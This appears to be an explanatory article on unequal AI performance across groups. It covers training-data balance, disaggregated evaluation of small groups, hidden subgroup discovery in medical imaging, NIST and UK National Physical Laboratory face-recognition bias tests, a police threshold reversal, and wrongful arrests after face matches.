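Alloula and colleagues looked for a way to tell for which groups a model's performance depends on their share of the training data. They took models already trained on a random sample and trained them further on 11 mixes, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points while the total amount of data stayed the same. The tasks were detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, cancer in skin images and toxic remarks in online comments.

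For the X-rays, raising a group's share of the training data from zero to 100% changed the model's accuracy on that group by less than one percentage point on average, whether the researchers divided patients by sex, race or age. The effect was larger for skin images, where leaving one source out of the training data made the model almost 10% less accurate on images from that source. It was also larger for comments divided by whether they mentioned sexual orientation, where accuracy on a group rose by about 9 percentage points on average as its share went from zero to 100%. This was also the most lopsided division in the study, since only 3% of the comments mentioned sexual orientation.

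Three factors commonly cited as explanations did not consistently predict these differences: whether a group was rare in the original sample, whether the model had performed poorly on it to begin with, and whether positive cases were unusually rare or common in it.

The researchers' own explanation is based on how the model represents its inputs. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer calculates the answer from that list. If X-rays of men and women with the same diagnosis produce similar lists, the last layer can learn about both sexes from examples of either, so the proportion of men and women in the training data hardly matters. If the lists are different, the model needs examples of each sex.

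They illustrated this with a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Half the digits were red and half green. Leaving one colour out of the further training made little difference, because colour has nothing to do with whether a number is odd. Leaving out the higher digits sharply reduced accuracy on them, because learning that 3 is odd does not help a network classify 7.

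They also proved a limit on how much the mix can matter:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2 × distance + change in overall accuracy

The distance measures how much the representations of two groups with the same correct answer differ. It runs from 0, when the representations are distributed identically, to 1, when they do not overlap. If the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

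The distances in practice were larger. The distance between the higher and lower digits was 0.17, which allows a change of 34 points. The distance between red and green digits was about half that, which still allows a change of around 17 points, although hardly any occurred. The proof also assumes that the representation stays fixed while the last layer trains. It shows that groups with very similar representations do not need a balanced mix, but not that groups with different representations do.

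The case for that stronger claim rests on experiments. Across the X-rays, skin images and comments, groups with more distinct representations tended to be more sensitive to their share of the training data, including when the researchers trained whole models from scratch. In another experiment, they made the representations of two groups about 13% more alike, and the effect of the training mix on accuracy disappeared, though it had been tiny to begin with.

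The idea may be most useful for deciding what to balance. In two large radiology models, balancing the training data by type of scanner or camera position raised average group accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by sex or race did little. A hospital whose patients are nearly all white might therefore gain more from adding images taken on a type of scanner missing from its data than from adding a more diverse set of patients, at least for this task.

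### Groups too small for these experiments

Most of these studies compare broad groups with hundreds or thousands of members, such as women, people over 60 or everyone who is not white. An average over such a group can hide a serious failure. Suppose one in 20 of the non-white people in a dataset belongs to a small community, and leaving that community out of training lowers the true positive rate for its members from 80% to 50%. The rate for non-white people as a whole would fall by 1.5 points. In the employment data that Ceccon and colleagues used, the racial gap varied by about 4 points between runs, so their experiment could easily have missed a drop of that size. Alloula and colleagues similarly note about their own results that a model may be insensitive to the split between white and non-white people and still depend on the mix of particular ethnic groups.

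Both methods need a fair number of examples from each group. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula only to groups above a minimum size, which was 50 examples in some datasets and 2,500 in others. Alloula and colleagues caution that their distances are less reliable for the skin images, where the smallest group had 60. Neither method could be applied to Treviranus's friend, who would be the only person in the group.

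The effect of missing data also depends on the task. Fluid around the lungs looks much the same in men and women, so a model can learn about one from the other. But a speech recogniser trained only on English cannot transcribe Welsh, and researchers have reduced errors on impaired speech by collecting recordings of it. The experiments on sex, age and race are consistent with this, but they weaken the case for blaming any gap between groups on missing data before checking the labels.

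### When to collect more

A developer who already has some examples of a group can test whether more would help before paying for them. The developer trains the model on a quarter of the examples, then half, then all of them, and plots the group's error each time. Chen and colleagues used curves like these to forecast the value of a larger dataset. If the error is still falling, more examples will probably help. If the curve is flat, the money may be better spent on correcting labels or measuring something new about each person. The test examples need trustworthy labels, or the curve will only show how well the model reproduces the labeling mistakes.

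The check can mislead when a group is almost absent from the data. Alloula and colleagues found that the mix mattered about twice as much at the extremes, where a group made up less than 10% or more than 90% of the data, as it did over the whole range. So a flat curve between 1,000 and 4,000 examples doesn't show that the first 100 were useless, and a group with no examples has no curve to check. Collecting data is the sensible place to start when a language, a type of scanner or a way of moving is missing from the training data. The new examples should resemble the people the system fails, since more film of typical wheelchair users may not help someone like Treviranus's friend.

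Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing rather than training. That makes sense for women in a census dataset, where a model can do without most of the examples. It is harder to follow when a developer has only 40 recordings of a rare speech disorder. Training on all 40 leaves none for testing, while holding back 20 halves the training data and still gives only a rough estimate of the error rate.

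## How can failures be found when the average looks good?

Suppose a system serves 10,000 people and is right for 99% of them, so it fails 100. If 50 of those failures fall in a group of 100 people, the system fails half of that group but only about 0.5% of the other 9,900 people. It is therefore 99 times as likely to fail a member of the group as anyone else.

Reporting error rates separately for each group (disaggregated evaluation) would reveal the problem. NIST tests face recognition this way. The lowest group accuracy, called the worst-group accuracy, is 50% here, no matter how small the group is. Someone still has to choose which groups to compare and which measure to use, and *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) warns that these choices influence the results.

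### Small groups

A perfect score in a small group is weak evidence that the system works well for that group. Suppose a company tests its system on 30 wheelchair users and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^30, which is 21% for an error rate of 5% and 4% for an error rate of 10%. A true rate of almost 10% therefore remains plausible.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a shortcut for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If n cases produce no errors, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n. This "rule of three" gives 10% for 30 people, close to the exact figure of 9.5%. To show that the error rate is below 1%, the company would need to test about 300 wheelchair users and find no errors. If wheelchair users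 make up 1% of the population, finding that many through random sampling would take about 30,000 people, so recruiting them directly makes more sense.

Finding a few errors leaves similar uncertainty. With three errors among 30 people, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 26%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used data from more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to look for groups of patients about whom two prediction models disagreed. The estimated disagreement was high for a small group defined by age and heart diagnosis, but it was too uncertain for the group to count as a high priority. Only the broad group of heart patients was large enough for a clear result. An audit that lists only statistically significant problems will therefore tend to leave out small groups, even when the system serves them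 badly.

Statisticians can reduce the uncertainty in a small group's estimate by borrowing information from other groups. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) proposes a method of this kind for categories with few labelled examples. Such methods generally pull a small group's estimate towards those of related groups, which makes it steadier but can also hide a real difference.

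### When groups multiply

Groups shrink quickly when an evaluator combines several attributes. Two sexes, five age bands, six skin tones and four settings make 2 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 240 groups. A test set of 10,000 people would average about 42 per group. If 100 of the 10,000 used wheelchairs, at least 140 of the groups would contain no wheelchair user.

Testing so many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, about 12 of the 240 would appear to differ even if the system treated everyone equally well. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so a gap counts only if chance would produce it at most about once in 5,000 tests. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for checking medical imaging models, uses a slightly less strict version and lets the evaluator ignore groups below a chosen size. Both measures reduce false alarms but make it easier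 to miss a real problem in a small group.

Combining attributes can reveal failures that checking each attribute separately misses. In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) trained standard image models to classify faces as male or female. They grouped the test photographs by personal attributes such as race and age, by conditions such as lighting and image quality, and then by combinations of the two. The table shows the results for one type of model on three collections of photographs.

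| Collection | All photographs | Worst single condition | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.34% | 86.59% (bright lighting) | 65.91% |
| FairFace | 92.78% | 83.38% (low image quality) | 71.74% |
| CelebA | 98.94% | 89.31% (blur) | 91.43% |

On UTKFace, accuracy for the worst combination was 65.91%, 26 percentage points below the average. Aslam and colleagues excluded small groups but do not give the cutoff. The score would fit 29 correct answers out of 44, so the group may contain only 44 photographs. If so, the 95% interval is about 51% to 78%. Even in a search through hundreds of groups, one with average accuracy would almost never score this low by chance, so the failure is probably real. The size of the gap is less certain, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be below that group's true accuracy.

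The CelebA figures look odd because blurry photographs scored 89.31% overall, yet the worst combination scored 91.43%. If the blurry photographs are divided into groups, at least one group must score 89.31% or less. The combinations probably left out blur, or the worst group was too small to include.

### Groups no one has named

Evaluators can combine only the attributes that someone has recorded. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried to find badly served groups without choosing them in advance. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, using 80% of a set of 223,228 chest X-rays. A second model, trained on ordinary pictures and captions, produced a numerical representation of each X-ray. A clustering program then used these representations and the first model's predictions to sort the X-rays into 15 groups.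 The researchers defined the groups using a tenth of the images and measured accuracy on another tenth (22,281 images).

The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as sex, age, race and camera position. The range was wider partly because enlarged hearts were present in 8% to 61% of cases, depending on the discovered group. But the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected also varied more, from 10% to 98%, compared with 39% to 60% for the recorded groups.

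The group with the lowest accuracy may not correspond to any kind of patient. The model classified almost every X-ray in it as showing an enlarged heart, and was wrong on 39% of them. Because the clustering uses the model's own predictions, it can put such images together even if the patients have nothing else in common. The group does show that many of the model's positive predictions are unreliable.

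Another group was associated with men who had a high body mass index, and the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it, with a margin of error of 10 points. The model detected 48% among all men and 47% among severely obese patients, so separate checks by sex and by weight would have missed the problem.

To test the method, Bissoto and colleagues created their own hidden groups. They added bright vertical lines, a hospital tag, or both to some X-rays, using each mark more often on images of enlarged hearts, and trained a new model on the altered images. Without any information about the marks, the clustering separated the four possible combinations (neither mark, either one, or both). It also revealed gaps in accuracy that checking for only one of the marks missed. This was a fairly easy test, since the marks were designed to have a strong effect.

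Groups found in real data are harder to confirm. One group on which the model did poorly included many patients with pacemakers, which suggested that the model was relying on the device. The researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, and its balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. But only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could be due to chance. In two other groups, both involving tubes and other support devices, the model detected 39% and 15% of enlarged hearts, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

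The groups also depend on the tools. When Bissoto and colleagues used a model trained on biomedical images to describe the X-rays, they found a group of older patients that had not appeared before, and the link with body mass index disappeared. They fixed the number of groups at 15, and the smallest contained 223 images. A method like this can find an overlooked type of patient, but it would put someone as unusual as Treviranus's friend into whichever large group was nearest.

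### When a gap is not a fault

A performance gap between groups does not by itself show that a model is faulty. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data, might perform better for some groups than for others.

Suppose half the patients in group A have a 5% risk of an illness and half have a 95% risk, while in group B half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. The best program calculates each patient's risk correctly and predicts the more likely outcome. It is right for 95% of group A and 60% of group B. The whole gap comes from what Chen and colleagues call noise, so no program with the same information could do better for group B.

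The choice of measure can also create a gap between groups. A program that labels every skin lesion benign is 98% accurate in a group where 2% of lesions are malignant and 90% accurate where 10% are. Sutariya and Petersen found significant differences in accuracy between groups of skin patients, apparently because cancer was more common in some groups than in others. They found no significant difference in the chance that the model would score a malignant lesion above a benign one, a measure that does not depend on how common cancer is.

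A model can also do equally well across groups on that ranking measure and still fail one group more often in use. On chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen found no significant racial gap in how well the model ranked patients. But at a single threshold, the share of patients with a disease whom the model wrongly cleared differed significantly between racial groups. The threshold caused this gap, and good ranking does not help patients whose disease goes undetected.

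Pfohl and colleagues suggest checks that give better evidence of a fault. An evaluator can compare a group with people from the whole population, weighted so that their recorded characteristics match the group's. If the gap disappears, the mix of characteristics explains it. Otherwise, the model may be missing something about the group. The evaluator can also check whether the model is calibrated within each group. The developer can also train a second model that uses each person's group as an input. If the second model predicts clearly better for a group, the original was less accurate for that group than it could have been.

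The researchers tried these checks on US census survey data. When they predicted who had public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved the results for nearly all groups, and people's other characteristics did not generally explain the gaps between groups. When they predicted who earned more than $50,000, the improvement was smaller and other characteristics explained more of the gaps. The insurance model's gaps are therefore more concerning, though a table of each group's accuracy could make the two models look alike.

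A model that gives everyone their group's average risk can pass these checks because it is perfectly calibrated for each group, but it cannot distinguish sick members from healthy ones. The checks also rely on recorded outcomes, so they can miss faults caused by label bias.

### Who runs the tests

Outsiders publish much more detailed tests than developers do, at least for the general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They scored each one from 0 to 3 for its detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and differences in performance between groups. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

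Google's release reports averaged 1.33 for their coverage of performance differences between groups, OpenAI's averaged 1.18, and Anthropic's averaged 0.67. A score of 1 means a vague mention without details. BigScience, an open research collaboration, averaged 2.33, while several other developers scored 0.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for these subjects, so nearly all of them were bound to cover at least one in detail, whereas a release report must address many others. The scores measure how fully a test is reported, so a bad test can score well if it is described in detail.

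The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation. Another said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it threatens their reputation more than gaps in performance do. Testing by outsiders is also biased, because it mostly covers popular models from the United States and China.

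### Why the group data is missing

Many organisations lack the data to run a disaggregated evaluation. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) states that most institutions that audit their systems have incomplete demographic data, because they never collected it, people declined to give it or the records are inconsistent. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age.

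Datasets record disability especially rarely. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) surveyed 36 datasets used in fairness research. Only three recorded disability or health conditions, and none of the 233 experiments described in enough detail to check used those records to compare groups.

Researchers also discard small groups that are in the data. Simson and colleagues looked at studies that used a well-known dataset of criminal risk scores from Florida, which has six racial categories. Of the 59 publications that made their method clear, 38 dropped some of the groups, 20 merged groups and one kept them all. No method that dropped or merged groups kept Asian or Native American people as a separate category. Most of the studies date from 2021 or earlier, but a check of papers from 2023 found largely the same practices.

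Official records often miss disabled people too. *Disability data futures* (2024) reports that current survey measures classify some disabled people as not disabled, and that barriers to data collection exclude others. A single yes-or-no question about disability would also put a deaf person, a wheelchair user and someone with a tremor in the same group, although a speech recogniser or a street camera may perform very differently for each of them.

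People also have good reasons to keep a disability private, since an employer or insurer might use it against them. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) adds that removing names may not protect someone with a rare condition. A common safeguard, k-anonymity, requires each record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. In a city of 100,000 people, a condition that affects one person in 10,000 affects about ten. If the records also sort people into ten age bands, each band has about one person with the condition, and a neighbour could easily work out who it is. To meet the k-anonymity requirement, the organisation would then have to remove the condition or the age, which are the details an evaluator needs. Data protection law can also restrict collecting such data.

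Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) requires organisations to report separate results for disabled people, but notes that disability data is easy to trace to individuals and needs stronger protection. It also requires a public registry of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers. Complaints can reveal a failure that affects a single person, without a database of everyone's disabilities, but only if that person realises the system made a mistake and can report it.

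## Whom does face recognition misidentify, and what happens to them?

The shortage of group data mostly doesn't affect face recognition, at least for age, sex and race. US agencies hold millions of photographs of travellers, visa applicants and people under arrest, along with each person's age, sex, and race or country of birth. NIST uses these photographs to measure false negatives and false positives by group, and the two errors have different causes.

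### Poor photographs and shifted scores

NIST attributes false negatives largely to image quality. Poor lighting can leave a dark face underexposed, and too much light can wash out a pale one. A camera that isn't adjusted for height will photograph very tall and very short people at an angle. In each case, the software may give two pictures of the same person a low similarity score.

The results in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) fit this explanation. In American mugshots, which police take with a standard photographic set-up, white and black people had the lowest false negative rates. In lower-quality photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates than others. The two sets contained different people, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that how a photograph is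 taken affects these errors more than the face in it does. Bad photographs can also make a whole system ineffective. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that an official review found a "sizeable portion" of Scottish custody images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for face recognition.

False positives also occur between excellent photographs. They are more common in a group when the software tends to give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from that group. NIST notes that this can happen when the training data contains too few of the group's faces, presumably because the algorithm has not learned which features distinguish them.

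A small shift in scores can greatly increase false matches. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and an operator sets the threshold four standard deviations above the average for group A. The false match rate for group A is then about 3 in 100,000. If group B's scores have the same spread but an average one standard deviation higher, the threshold is three standard deviations above that average, and the false match rate is about 135 in 100,000, more than 40 times as high. In a search through 1,000 strangers from the same group, the chance of at least one false match is about 3% for someone in group A and 74% for someone in group B.

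The ratio between the groups' false match rates depends on the threshold. If the operator raises the threshold by another standard deviation, group B's rate falls to group A's old rate, but group A's rate falls by a larger factor, so the ratio grows from 43 to about 110. A stricter threshold can therefore protect both groups while making the inequality between them look worse.

Giving each group its own threshold would solve this in theory, but NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a system usually cannot change its configuration according to who is in the photograph. Grother and colleagues add that most academic studies miss the problem because they compare groups' false negatives at equal false positive rates, which in effect gives each group a separate threshold.

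### From Gender Shades to the current tests

Much of the public concern about biased face recognition goes back to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, and found that the programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Grother and colleagues object that people have widely cited this kind of result against face recognition, which is a different task. A gender classifier chooses between two categories it has learned, while a recognition algorithm compares two faces it has usually never seen. *Gender Shades* still prompted NIST to begin its own tests of differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

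In 2019, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and false negative rates usually by a factor of less than 3. In high-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from East Asia, West Africa and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In American mugshots, they were most common among American Indians. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

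Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which supports the idea that training data partly causes the gap in false positives between groups. A few very accurate search algorithms showed no detectable gap, so such gaps are not inevitable.

In 2022, NIST published a report on ways to summarise such differences in a single number. One method divides the highest group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If three groups have a false positive rate of 0.1% and a fourth has a rate of 10%, the geometric mean is about 0.32% and the result is about 32. The result would be the same if all four rates were a thousand times lower, so this method doesn't measure how common the errors are.

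Algorithms still differ widely in how much their false positive rates vary between groups. NIST's 2025 guide to its results cites cases in which the rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another case, the rate was no more than three times that of Eastern European women.

These ratios partly reflect who was in the database. It contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, so a search for an East Asian woman had the most chances to produce a false match. If nearly all false matches are between people of the same sex and region, correcting for these numbers reduces the factor for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raises the factor for West African women from 19 to about 50.

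In August 2026, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that differences in accuracy between developers were narrowing. But the following month, Singal (2026) found in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between demographic groups persisted in NIST's latest verification results, even as the leading developers changed places.

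A large ratio between two tiny false match rates matters little for unlocking a phone, but it matters much more for searching a large database. If the rate is 1 in 10 million for one group and 1 in 100,000 for another, a thief who tries a stolen phone will almost certainly fail in either case. In a search of 19 million photographs, the same rates would produce an average of about 2 and 190 false matches. The industry's usual defence, that the difference between the two rates is still small, is therefore much weaker for such searches than for phones.

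Live cameras usually compare passers-by with a much shorter watchlist, and false alerts can be very rare. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that railway police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces and had one false match. A single false match cannot show whether a system treats groups equally. The trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests, but fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Essex Police stopped using its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the data protection regulator's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026).

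### The UK's Police National Database

British police also search old photographs to identify unknown suspects. An officer compares a picture from a security camera, phone or doorbell with about 19 million images of people in custody, which police forces share through the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. The software, from the German company Cognitec, dates from 2020.

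The Home Office commissioned a face recognition test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, which describes it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers photographed 401 volunteers, most from acting agencies and the rest police cadets. They searched for these people in a database of about 180,000 images, with equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches with the right person in the database and 3,914 with that person removed.

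With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where that person was in the database. The problem arose when the right person was missing, because anyone it returned was then a stranger. The table shows how often the software found the right person and how often it wrongly returned someone else at each threshold. The groups are those of the person in the search photograph.

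| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for black women, 0.4% for black men and 0.1% for white women. The overall rate for black people was 5.5%, but almost all of those false positives were for women. The rate for black women was about 100 times the rate for white women, though this ratio is imprecise because there were very few errors for white women. At 0.70, the ratio was only about five, but 72% of searches for black women who were not in the database produced a false match.

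A threshold of 0.90 eliminated the false positives in the test but produced more false negatives. At that threshold, the software missed 17% of the black men, 9.5% of the white men and 1% of the Asian men who were in the database, though a missed match usually helps a suspect.

A false positive puts someone whose photograph is already in the database at risk, because police may treat them as a suspect. The software tends to return people of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the search photograph, so the risk also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated who would be wrongly returned as the top match if searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of these people, although they account for about 7% of the arrests used in the calculation. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests, and Black women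 9%, compared with 1% of arrests.

The real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, so each search has many more chances of a false match. Real search images are also often worse than the volunteers' photographs, which were mostly sharp and well framed. The laboratory's rates therefore help show how groups differ, but they don't measure how often police searches produce errors.

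### A threshold raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. Internal documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold for possible matches. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias.

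The higher threshold would have removed possible matches from about 10,500 of the 25,000 searches made each month. Whether the police were right to complain depends on how many of those matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If the same was true of real searches, most of the lost leads would have been false. But a blurred image from a security camera may get a low score even against a photo of the right person, so the higher threshold may also have removed many useful leads. The police could find out by checking a sample of the lost matches against cases they later solved.

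The Home Office and the police chiefs declined to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office has said that the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches at the setting the police use. Based on the laboratory's results, that rate implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

### The replacement algorithm

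The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia for a national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it on the same volunteers and photographs. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no match to the wrong person scored more than 3,051, so any threshold between these scores gave no errors for any group.

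Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a lower threshold, where the overall false positive rate was 2%, the rate was 3.8% for black women and 1.1% for white women. Differences at this setting were not statistically significant, and the ratio was still much smaller than the old software's at a similar overall rate. At a much higher threshold, the new algorithm missed 5% of people overall, 9.8% of black women and 4.7% of black men.

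A perfect score on 401 people doesn't guarantee perfect results in use. The test included 60 black women, so by the rule of three, up to 5% of black women could in principle trigger a false match. A rate that high is unlikely under the same conditions, because correct matches scored clearly higher than strangers did. But in a search of 19 million images, the best-scoring stranger will probably score higher than in the test, and correct matches from poor photographs will probably score lower. The two ranges may then overlap, and the police will again have to choose between more false matches and more missed ones.

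In March 2026, the policing minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that police would test the new service over the coming months. She added that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). By November 2026, the Home Office described the algorithm as "without bias" and promised that forces could start using it in 2027. The laboratory's finding is narrower than the Home Office's claim, because it applies to a range of thresholds and one set of photographs.

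### Wrongful arrests

In January 2026, a month after the test results came out, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that a search of the national database had matched him with a suspect in a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Officers held him for almost ten hours, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. He says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard.

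Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had already wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action but kept the photograph, and they took another when they arrested him the second time. He is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

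South Wales Police settled a similar claim in November 2025. Someone had reported a stalker and supplied a picture, which an officer ran through the force's software. One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable* gives the claimant's side of what happened next. The software ranked the claimant, a black man, 32nd among the suggested matches, with a score of 37.3%, but the operator still named him as a possible match. Officers arrested him, searched his home and car, copied data from his devices and checked his immigration status, although he is British. After about 13 hours, his solicitor asked to see the suspect's picture and immediately saw that it showed someone else.

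Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, says officers in London detained him for 30 minutes after live face recognition cameras misidentified him. He and another claimant challenged the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, but the court found it lawful. GB News' *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'* reports that both intend to appeal.

In the United States, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* puts the number of wrongful arrests linked to the technology at more than a dozen. One of the best-known settlements came in 2024, when Detroit agreed to pay Robert Williams $300,000 over his arrest in 2020. Other cases are still in court:

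- Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors' case collapsed, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union.
- In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed his claim against the detective to proceed, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge held that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated match.
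- Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent about six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time. She is suing the city of Fargo and one of its detectives for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Part of her detention in Tennessee also involved alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case.

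These cases cannot show how often wrongful arrests happen, or whether they follow the same racial pattern as the test results. Nobody publishes a count of arrests that began with a face match. Internal documents from November 2025 recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the British database, but that only means no force had reported one. Choudhury, Dillon, Osorio and Lipps all had evidence that they were somewhere else, and someone who had been at home alone would find it much harder to prove that the software was wrong.

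### The match and the decision to arrest

In all these cases, the software returned the wrong person and people acted on the result. Better software would make this mistake less often, but people might still act on the wrong matches that remained.

Many police searches set no minimum similarity score and return a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces. Grother and colleagues point out that such a search has a false positive rate of 100%, because it returns candidates even when the right person is not in the database. A human reviewer then has to reject the false matches. Grother and colleagues cite studies in which people compared unfamiliar faces poorly, with results that varied with the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person pictured.

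Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the culprit is in the database in half of them. The software ranks the right person first in those 500 searches and an innocent lookalike first in the other 500. A reviewer who accepts 95% of the right people and 20% of the lookalikes will pass on 475 culprits and 100 innocent people. About one lead in six is then wrong, and a better algorithm could have avoided those errors only by returning nobody.

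British police rules require a trained operator and an investigating officer to look at each possible match, and then to find other evidence before acting. Thames Valley Police initially told Choudhury that bias in the technology may have contributed to his arrest. It later defended the arrest, saying officers had made their own visual assessment. But the software had picked him out of millions of people because his face resembled the suspect's, so officers seeing the same resemblance was not independent evidence. A second officer looking at the same two pictures may make the same mistake. A phone record, a witness who had not seen the match or a check of where he was that day would have been a better test.

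The South Wales case is a clearer example of human error. The operator chose the claimant even though the software had ranked 31 people above him and given him a score of 37.3%, which his lawyers describe as far below a reasonable level of 70%. NIST warns that scores of this kind are not probabilities, so his score did not mean there was a 37.3% chance that he was the stalker.

In the Lipps case, the search photograph came from a fake identity card the suspect had used. Even a perfect match would have shown only whose face was on the card, not who was carrying it. Lipps's complaint alleges that her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the security footage, and that the detective failed to investigate properly before asking for a warrant. A neighbouring police department ran the search, and the detective is not accused of doing so. Lacsina reports in *Woman jailed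 for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* that police have acknowledged errors in the investigation.

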